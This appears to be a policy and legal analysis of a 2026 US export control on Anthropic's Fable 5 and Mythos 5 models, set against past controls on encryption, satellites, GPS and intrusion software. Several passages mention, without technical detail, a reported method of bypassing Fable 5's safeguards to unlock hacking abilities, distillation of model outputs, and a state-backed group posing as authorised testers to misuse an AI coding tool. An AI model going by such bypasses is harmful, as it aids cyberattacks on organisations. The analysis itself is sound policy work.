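Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal. He wrote in a letter of 30 June, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW reports that Anthropic also committed to detect and address security risks proactively. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

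The company described its side of the arrangement in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which lists four commitments:

1. Government partners get early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the model and its safeguards before broad release.
2. Anthropic tells the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them.
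3. It sets up teams for joint security research and gives the government computing power for testing.
4. It works with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier led to more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary programming.

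Some of these commitments extended work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. But the first and third could be expensive, and Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's main product off the market. Lutnick's reservation also makes them less voluntary than they appear in Anthropic's list.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's first letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is the power to impose interim controls under the 2018 Act's section on emerging and foundational technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The other, under a regulation on foreign military intelligence (§ 744.22(b)), lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence by letter if there is an unacceptable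 risk that an item will be diverted to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The military-intelligence ground fits the models' abilities better than it fits the scope of the order. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave the Bureau a factual basis for its concern, because the models could reportedly help with cyberattacks. But the regulation names particular countries, and the letter also covered Canadians, Germans and everyone else who was not American. The firm called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". If officials had defended the wider scope by arguing that a Russian intelligence officer could open an account through somebody in Canada, they would still have had to explain why the officer could not do the same through an American.

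The emerging-technology ground has no such geographical limit, but Congress attached a procedure to it. Four members of the House of Representatives asked in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process before identifying the models as an emerging technology. The Bureau avoided this section when it restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022 because it thought public comment would take too long, but in 2026 it used the interim power within a day of hearing from Amazon.

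The House members also asked for the evidence that foreign military intelligence might use the models. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that Lutnick did not say in his letter which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

### What was new in the order

#### The model as the controlled item

Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the Commerce Department had applied technology controls to a whole AI model and not just to its source code or weights. Even the AI Diffusion Rule covered only model weights.

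The distinction matters because the 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of something else. A drawing of a missile part is controlled technology because a manufacturer needs it to make the part. Lutnick's letter did not identify anything that someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. The regulations do include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996, so the drafters cannot have been thinking of AI models like these.

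Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that some of a model's answers might count as technology if they contain information a user needs to develop a controlled item. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. The theory would also support only a much narrower control, since most answers have nothing to do with weapons or other controlled items.

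#### Remote access as an export

Customers of Fable 5 never received its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the Bureau regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the Bureau did not already have this power, though legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

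The government's best reply is that a user can copy a model from its answers, which is called distillation, and so get some of what makes it valuable. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation with object code, whose release is not a deemed export even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The Bureau also wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release.

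The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the regulations but less so as an assessment of the danger. Anthropic disclosed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges in September 2026, which suggests that competitors think distillation is worth a great deal of effort. Congress could reasonably decide to control it, but that doesn't settle whether it had already done so in 2018. The Bureau avoided that question in its November 2026 rule on rented chips by controlling the chips.

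#### One company and every foreigner

The Bureau had used is-informed letters against American companies before. It sent them to Nvidia in 2025 about certain products for China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Those letters covered hardware for one destination, so Nvidia could keep selling the same products elsewhere.

The letter to Anthropic also contained no measurement that other developers could compare with their own models. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could instead publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items with no entry on the control list. Developers would then know which technical features concerned the government. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's similar complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

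### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. On 23 June one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order. Legion, an American company that makes litigation technology, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada.

Legion argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, and it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind US sanctions, bars the President from restricting such materials. But Lutnick had relied on the export control statute, which contains no such bar.

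Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on these arguments, and the department can still use its legal theory in another letter. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A control that lasts less than three weeks is hard to challenge because the government can end the dispute before a judge decides it.

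### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic and the government argued about availability, but their positions did not quite contradict each other. Anthropic's claim was about what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, while officials were concerned with everything the underlying model could do.

#### The results in the Amazon report

On 12 June Anthropic described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen as few, minor and already known, and said that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work. At the end of the month it added that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested at least eight models, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model.

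Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial reason to want this result. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, gave it some outside support when she read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the findings warranted. Her opinion is better evidence than Anthropic's because she had no product to restore, but Anthropic chose to show her the report.

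Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. By 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts had signed it, including people at Nvidia and Adobe. By 16 June the total was nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, SC Media reports. They named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and a Chinese Kimi model as alternatives. Many signatories had worked on vulnerabilities professionally, though some also had an interest in keeping a useful tool.

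The evidence for Anthropic's narrow claim is therefore fairly good. An administration official's reply to Axios did not address that claim. The official said that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos set, so the administration did not regard them as national security threats.

#### The underlying model

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested two of the relevant models on "The Last Ones", its simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In its first results, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had completed it. The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published updated results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table adds the number of attempts an attacker would need for a 90 per cent chance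 of at least one success, if attempts are independent.

| Model | First result | Attempts needed | Later result | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7 | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 11 | 3 of 10 | 7 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to measure the gap well. In the later results, the two models together succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would still put one ahead by three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time.

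Other test results are mixed. The newer Mythos Preview completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. But GPT-5.5 did better than the original Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking exercises. As in the Kimi K3 tests, nobody was defending the simulated networks.

AISI tested Mythos Preview, whereas the order covered Mythos 5, a later model. Even when announcing the end of the controls, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model", which supports the government's case. Based on the evidence from June 2026, GPT-5.5 was a serious alternative to Mythos but probably less capable.

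GPT-5.5 would also not count as foreign availability under the formal procedure, which considers only sources outside US jurisdiction. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, is better evidence that the order denied foreigners little of what was in the Amazon report, because the Commerce Department could not have recalled it but could have sent OpenAI the same letter. But nobody claimed that Kimi K2.7 could match Mythos 5. The House members asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one model, whether unrestricted open-weight models had it too, and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard.

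### Did officials argue from future improvement?

In the known passages of his three letters, Lutnick does not argue that later versions of the technology will be more dangerous. In the first, he wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy these two models. He cited no facts to support this, which is why News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The second letter concerned diversion and safeguards. The third set terms for future models, but as a condition for lifting the control, not as a reason for imposing it.

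The department's public statements were brief and offered no forecast. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, said it had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Unnamed officials gave two other kinds of reason, one about Anthropic's conduct and one about timing. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. On timing, an official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first, to make sure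 the government's own systems were "hardened enough".

This last remark comes closest to an argument for anticipatory control, because the official saw delay as useful for giving defenders time to prepare, and the remark applies to models that do not exist yet. But the danger it describes comes from an ability that Mythos already had. The official did not cite the greater danger of future models as a reason to deny foreigners the current one.

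Commentators gave the more forward-looking readings. Hoefer presented his argument about irreversible spread as the best case for a capability-based test and did not attribute it to any official. Even that argument does not depend on AI continuing to improve.

He also mentioned a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. That would be a reason to restrict access now to hold back a rival's later models. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

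The R Street Institute, a think tank, saw the order as selective treatment of a disfavoured company. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This history makes the suspicion reasonable, but the order followed a specific warning from Amazon, the department lifted it within three weeks, and OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the administration's request.

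The June order was anticipatory mainly in its legal basis, since Lutnick invoked a power over emerging technologies. An 18-day control would make little sense as a response to expected improvement, even though there was good evidence that models would improve. In February AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. But at that doubling time, the length grows by only about 9 per cent in 18 days.

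### Applying the two tests

The result of each test depends on which danger officials meant to prevent.

| Danger to be prevented | Incremental-risk test | Capability-based test |
|---|---|---|
| What Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 | No control, because other models gave the same results | Control, along with every other model that gave the same results |
| What users could get from Fable 5 if they defeated all its safeguards | Control, if such a defeat is likely enough and the alternatives are materially weaker | Control |
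| What users could get from Mythos 5 directly | Control while the alternatives are materially weaker | Control |

Under the incremental-risk test, the Amazon report alone could not justify the order. The case for restricting Fable 5 has to come from the chance of a much worse failure. It can be written as

added risk = u × s × (M − A),

where u is the chance that somebody defeats the safeguards broadly, s is the share of the resulting harm that happens before Anthropic stops it, M is the harm an attacker could do with the full abilities of Mythos 5, and A is the harm the same attacker could do with the best alternative.

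Anthropic had some evidence that u was small in the short run. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked most of its hacking abilities. But on the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that somebody would probably find one eventually. That forecast weakens the company's case, because a model can become more dangerous after release even if it doesn't change.

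Anthropic cut off every user within five hours of receiving the letter, so a government that waited for a serious failure could still have prevented much of the harm. It could not have prevented all of it, because an attacker already inside a network would no longer need the model, and a competitor who had copied the model's answers could keep them. Still, being able to shut down a hosted model quickly is a good reason to watch it closely before restricting it.

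Mythos 5 has few safeguards to defeat, so the gap between M and A matters most. The test results suggest the gap was real in June but perhaps not large. By December Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5 in British tests, so a control on Mythos 5 would have lost much of its justification within six months. An incremental-risk test would have supported restricting Mythos 5 to trusted users for part of that time, which Anthropic was already doing by choice.

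Anthropic has since proposed a similar test for bypasses. The framework it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others has four criteria. The first is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The reported bypass would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an obvious interest in this choice of criteria, but officials could apply them with their own measurements.

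A capability-based test gives the government a simpler argument for a much broader control. If the ability to find and exploit those vulnerabilities was enough to justify a licence requirement, then GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and even Haiku 4.5 needed licences too. Anthropic warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The government did not restrict those three models, so it was not applying the test in this form.

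The official who spoke of a bar set by Mythos implied a higher threshold. That would explain why the administration left other models alone, but it defines the threshold by a product rather than a measurement. In AISI's later results, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack three times in ten, as often as Mythos Preview had in the first results. GPT-5.5 had therefore reached the bar if the bar was the first version of Mythos Preview, but not if it was the newer version or Mythos 5.

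Neither test explains why the control ended when it did. Between 12 and 30 June the underlying model's abilities did not change, and officials cited no new alternative to it. Anthropic added a classifier and accepted the government's terms. The classifier reduced what users could get from Fable 5, but if Anthropic was right about the alternatives, it blocked only what attackers could already get elsewhere. The terms probably mattered more, because they gave officials early access to Anthropic's next models and a stated reason to restrict them again.

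## What became of controls on encryption, satellites and intrusion software

The encryption controls of the 1990s lasted for years, and the officials who ran them never expected to stop the technology for good. Even so, critics of the June 2026 order often argue that governments have tried and failed to control software. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites the encryption controls and a 2013 rule on hacking tools, and concludes that control becomes "unfeasible" when the target is code. Controls on satellites and satellite navigation ran into similar trouble, although neither can cross a border as a file.

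### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and a key of b bits has 2<sup>b</sup> possible values. If an eavesdropper has no better method than trying every key, each extra bit doubles the work.

The United States long treated encryption as a munition. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to take mass-market programs off the munitions list if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no specific analysis behind that number, which was probably a political compromise.

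Intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read foreign communications once strong encryption was built into the software everybody used. In the mid-1990s much of the traffic they intercepted was still unencrypted, so the danger was mainly in the future. Senior officials accepted that interception would decline in the long run and wanted to delay the decline. They also valued export licensing because it required companies to show the government how their products worked.

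Officials judged the danger of encryption abroad by the number of users. According to the National Research Council, they saw no threat in two copies of a good program, but thought 20 million might be one. From 1993 the government investigated Philip Zimmermann, whose free program PGP encrypted email and had spread over the internet. It closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

The 40-bit limit soon looked weak. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit message in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, trying every b-bit key takes 2<sup>b</sup>/830,000 seconds.

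| Key length | Time to try every key | When most US companies could export it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 15 days | 1992 |
| 56 bits | 2,750 years | 1996, if they promised to develop a spare-key system; 1998 without the promise |
| 128 bits | 10<sup>25</sup> years | 2000, after a technical review |

The National Research Council assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubled every 18 months. Each bit added to a key would then offset 18 months of progress, and moving from a 40-bit key to a 56-bit key would offset 24 years. The council recommended free export of products using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method, and expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade.

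In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine's custom chips tested about 90 billion keys a second, roughly 100,000 times the student's rate for three times the price. The forecast was based on steady progress in ordinary computers and left out cheap special-purpose ones, much as the 1990s computer thresholds mostly left out clusters.

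### Counting foreign encryption products

Opponents of the controls tried to show that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. By March 1996, Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated the foreign part of the survey and found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES, and the average quality of the foreign products was comparable to that of American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the study.

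The government disputed the quality of foreign products. In a report quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Commerce Department concluded that American encryption was "on the whole" superior. The report relied on a classified survey of 28 products, and officials blacked out the analysis in the public version.

The National Research Council examined the brochures and manuals for some foreign security products and found serious faults. One British program, for example, accepted a one-character key. But the Council had no reason to think that American products were better on average. A reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened the protected files of four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

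The number of products is also a poor guide to how many people use them. Most foreign products only encrypted, whereas customers wanted encryption built into their browser, word processor or email program. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found no foreign general-purpose software that included it. Foreign companies therefore did not yet offer a good substitute for the American products that the controls restricted.

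The National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so a limit on their products affected most buyers. But the major powers already used their own ciphers, some of them practically unbreakable. Few Americans used encryption either, although they were legally free to, so lack of interest probably explained part of the low use abroad.

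Officials judged foreign availability by what foreigners could buy at the time of the decision, while companies worried about what rivals would sell next. The exporters in this dispute therefore also relied on a forecast, which they used to argue against the control.

### The relaxations of 1996 to 2000

The government did not have to lift the controls in response to the surveys. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that when President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, he made the usual foreign availability provisions inapplicable.

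The Clinton administration first let companies export encryption of any strength if it had "key recovery", meaning that a third party kept a spare key that investigators could obtain. Companies could also export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop such a system. Businesses and privacy groups objected, and foreign competitors told customers that American products had a back door for the US government.

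In 1998 the administration dropped the promise for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any length to most non-government customers after a technical review, except in seven countries it considered sponsors of terrorism. The rules followed in January 2000. That October the government loosened them further for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union, which had just removed most of its internal controls.

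Several pressures contributed to the change, and none alone explains its timing. Foreign competition was growing, and George Washington University says that the survey Hoffman ran there "arguably" led to changes. A federal appeals court ruled in May 1999 that the Commerce Department's rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, although other courts had upheld similar controls.

The government kept some of the controls it wanted. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials still reviewed products before sale, received reports on exports, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

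The main limit on mass-market encryption therefore lasted between six and eight years. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much it delayed the spread of strong encryption. Other obstacles clearly mattered too, since about half of web pages still loaded without encryption 17 years after the controls ended, at the start of 2017.

### The cost of weak encryption

The National Research Council estimated that the controls affected a market worth between several hundred million and many tens of billions of dollars a year. That range is too wide to settle whether the controls were worth the lost sales. The harm is clearer in the case of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. An advisory committee to the US government reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption made up no more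 than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies were losing sales of other software as well.

American users also got weaker products. Making two versions of a program was expensive, so many companies sold the exportable one everywhere. Americans could buy in shops a Netscape browser with 128-bit keys, but the version most people downloaded was limited to 40 bits.

The damage outlasted the controls. Developers had built "export-grade" encryption into the software that secures web connections, and many servers continued to accept it. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, which worked in four steps:

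1. A browser sent a website a list of the encryption methods it supported.
2. An attacker between them changed the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The website replied with a weak 512-bit key, and a bug made the browser accept a key it had not asked for.
4. The attacker broke the key and could read or alter the traffic.

A 512-bit RSA key is much weaker than its length suggests, because an attacker can factor a large number instead of trying every key. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) traces the weak encryption directly to the US export rules. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable when the flaw became public. A week later, the popular sites that still accepted the weak keys included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange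 Commission.

Logjam, an attack that researchers disclosed that May, used a similar trick against another way of agreeing on a key. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. The fault lay in the protocol, so it affected every modern browser. Adrian later told Threatpost that the repairs were not difficult and that only about 1 per cent of servers still supported the weak method. But for 15 years after the government allowed strong encryption, attackers could have used the weak kind against Americans as easily as against foreigners.

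Adrian and colleagues also found evidence that stronger encryption had not ended interception. Many servers relied on the same few large prime numbers, so an agency that did one enormous calculation for a common prime could then quickly break individual connections that used it. Leaked documents about the National Security Agency's attacks on private networks were consistent with the agency having done this for a 1,024-bit prime. Officials were right that their work would get harder, but they found other ways to continue some of it.

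### Commercial satellites on the munitions list

The satellite controls followed a Chinese launch failure. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite from the American company Loral crashed just after take-off. American engineers helped review the accident, and a congressional committee later concluded that their advice could help China build more reliable missiles. Congress moved commercial communications satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

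The forecast was about know-how, as in the Bucy report. Congress worried more about what Chinese engineers would learn from launching the satellites than about the satellites themselves. But the change also covered sales to allies, and a foreign satellite with even one controlled American part needed US permission.

American satellite companies lost much of their market. By one widely quoted industry figure, the US share of commercial satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. By another, the US share of satellite manufacturing averaged 83 per cent before 1999 and about 50 per cent afterwards.

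The controls probably caused only part of this fall. The first figure starts four years before the law changed. Telecommunications companies ordered fewer satellites after their industry slumped in 2001, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors. Customers buy so few large satellites each year that a handful of orders can change the shares substantially. Comparing American companies' sales at home and abroad would provide better evidence, because buyers in the United States did not need an export licence.

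There is more direct evidence that the controls created a market for substitutes. The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, advertised a satellite model as free of parts controlled under US munitions rules. China bought several and launched them on its own rockets. The company stopped selling the model by 2013, after the State Department investigated an American supplier whose controlled parts had ended up in the supposedly free satellites.

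The control kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but it probably did little to delay the rockets. Engineers had already given their advice, and China began a long run of successful launches in late 1996. In 2007 it launched a communications satellite it had built for Nigeria, although the satellite failed the next year.

In January 2013, after years of complaints from the industry, Congress gave the President back the power to move satellites off the munitions list. In 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites and parts to the Commerce Department's list. The stricter treatment had lasted 15 years for most customers, and it continues for China because Congress kept the ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there.

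### The degraded GPS signal

Until May 2000, the American military deliberately made the civilian signal from its Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, and kept the precise signal for itself and its allies. This restricted a service rather than exports, but as with export controls, the purpose was to deny possible enemies the best version of a technology.

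The policy lasted about ten years and became less effective well before it ended. A ground station at a known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction that reduces a nearby receiver's error to a few metres. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations for ships, correcting an error that another part of the government had introduced.

President Clinton stopped the degradation of the civilian signal because civilian users wanted better accuracy and the military could now deny the signal in a particular region instead. That ability still worried foreign governments. The European Union approved developing its own system, Galileo, in 2002, two years after the civilian signal improved. European officials did not want their transport and industry to depend on a foreign military, and they also wanted work for European companies.

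China had started its BeiDou system in 1994. Chinese military accounts say that the armed forces lost track of two missiles during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 and suspected that the United States had interfered with GPS. Whether or not it had, the suspicion added to the case for an independent system. China would probably have wanted one anyway in case of war with the United States.

Galileo began offering services in December 2016, and China completed BeiDou's worldwide network in 2020. The United States had kept its advantage for decades, mostly because a rival system was expensive and difficult to build. Foreign users relied on GPS because it was free and worked well. The United States gave them a reason to pay for alternatives by reserving the power to degrade its signal.

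### Intrusion software

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their control list in 2013, after human rights groups found that repressive governments were using commercial hacking tools to spy on critics. The control was therefore mainly a response to existing abuse, whereas the encryption limits had been based on a forecast.

*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) examines the wording of the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. The controls defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The controls applied to products for creating, delivering or operating such software, and to the technology for developing it.

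This definition describes what a program does, but the difference between an attack and a security test is usually whether the computer's owner has agreed to it. A tester hired to break into a bank's network uses the same tools as a criminal. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small working attack to prove it to the manufacturer, and sending that proof abroad could require a licence. The drafters exempted some common tools, such as debuggers, but Ruohonen and Kimppa thought the wording could still cover large parts of the security industry. The definition also missed some attacks, since many flaws in websites can be exploited without running any outside instructions.

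The problem became clearer in May 2015, when the Commerce Department proposed its own version. The department said the rule would cover products for testing network security, and that controlled technology included "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities. Google called the proposal dangerously broad and vague, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected on behalf of researchers. Security companies including FireEye and Synack formed a coalition against it. The department withdrew the proposal within about two months.

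The United States then asked the other Wassenaar members to change the entry and tried to have the concept of intrusion software removed. The members kept it, but by 2018 they had exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The Commerce Department issued a narrower rule in October 2021, with an exception for most defensive work.

The original entry on intrusion software never took effect in the United States, so its main burden there was the effort of opposing it. Other countries adopted it sooner, and in 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty, even though such contests help manufacturers find and repair flaws.

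No good measure exists of how much the control reduced the trade in spyware. Its clearest benefit is that it gave governments a way to punish sellers. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with supplying surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. The threat of prosecution can deter companies with offices, employees and bank accounts, even though the law cannot stop people from copying software.

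### Can governments control software?

The encryption case supports a narrower lesson than critics usually draw. The government could not keep strong encryption from a foreign army or a determined programmer. At one point it allowed the export of a book containing the source code for several ciphers, but not a disk with the same code. Officials reasoned that having to type in the code was an extra obstacle, and that people could make mistakes doing it, though the obstacle was small for anyone who really wanted the code.

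The controls worked better on ordinary products because those products came from a few large American companies. Most users accept whatever encryption is built into their software, so limiting Netscape or Microsoft to 40-bit keys could weaken the protection of people who didn't know the limit existed. If the agencies gained useful intelligence from those years, most of it probably came from people who had not looked for stronger encryption.

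The value of that intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the harm the controls did. The best available evidence is the judgement of people who saw some of the secret material, such as the National Research Council committee, 13 of whose 16 members had security clearances. The committee thought that the controls had helped intelligence gathering and wanted to keep some of them to "buy time" for the agencies to adapt, but it also judged that the benefits of relaxing them were worth the risk. This supports temporary controls that are gradually relaxed more than permanent ones. The committee could not have considered the harm from FREAK and Logjam, which nobody discovered for another 19 years.

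Open-weight AI models resemble encryption fairly closely, since anyone can copy them and no one can recall the copies. During the Biden administration, a commentary from CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, raised the question of how officials could restrict the movement of software, particularly open-source software. But a large model needs far more computing power than a cipher, so chip controls can still limit what people do with a copy.

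The encryption cases are poor evidence that a government cannot stop access to a particular closed model. The Foreign Policy In Focus article argues that a trained model is a file that can cross a border in seconds, but Anthropic's customers never had the file. When the company withdrew its models in June, no copies remained abroad unless somebody had stolen the weights. The capability could still spread if competitors trained a similar model, with or without distillation.

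Stopping access for only some people is harder. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group, posing as a security company doing authorised tests, had used Anthropic's programming tool to attack about 30 organisations. As with intrusion software, the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Like the encryption limits, the June order also affected domestic users, since Anthropic's American customers lost Fable 5 too.

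GPS is the closer precedent for a closed model. In both cases the owner runs the service and can reduce or withdraw it without recovering anything from the user, which gives foreign governments the same reason to look for a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries could train leading models of their own. They recommend that governments negotiate guaranteed access to American models and keep open-weight models as a reserve. But a country that wanted an alternative to GPS had to wait many years for somebody to launch the satellites, whereas in July 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the closed ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

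## How one control becomes a precedent for the next

The Commerce Department withdrew its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, but later controls can still build on them in three ways. A court ruling can set a precedent that later courts have to follow. An administrative habit forms when an agency uses a power once, finds that it works and uses it again. A political example changes what companies and foreign governments expect, even if the agency never uses the power again.

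### Why export controls rarely make binding law

A court can set a binding precedent only if somebody sues and the case lasts until a judge decides it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version, and it lets companies ask a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary. The 2018 Act exempts nearly all export control decisions from those duties and from that kind of lawsuit. Companies can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but those claims are harder to win. The 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies requires public comment, but companies have no ordinary way to enforce that requirement in court.

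An is-informed letter leaves a judge even less to examine. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not publish these letters, and the Act keeps licence applications confidential. The public usually learns of a letter from its recipient, so other companies can't easily check whether the Bureau treats every company alike.

Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a security clearance. They defer less on whether an agency has a power at all. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued on a Lawfare podcast that the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make developers submit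 models for vetting before release.

Even a successful lawsuit may leave no precedent. A federal appeals court ruled against the encryption rules in May 1999, but then withdrew its opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before that panel ruled. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable 5 also ended without a ruling when the government removed the restriction.

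### Letters, holding categories and interim rules

Administrative habits form more easily. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China. Six weeks later the Bureau published its general rule on advanced chips. The letter stopped sales while officials drafted the rule, which then applied the same limits to Nvidia's competitors. By early December, no comparable rule for AI models had followed the June 2026 letter.

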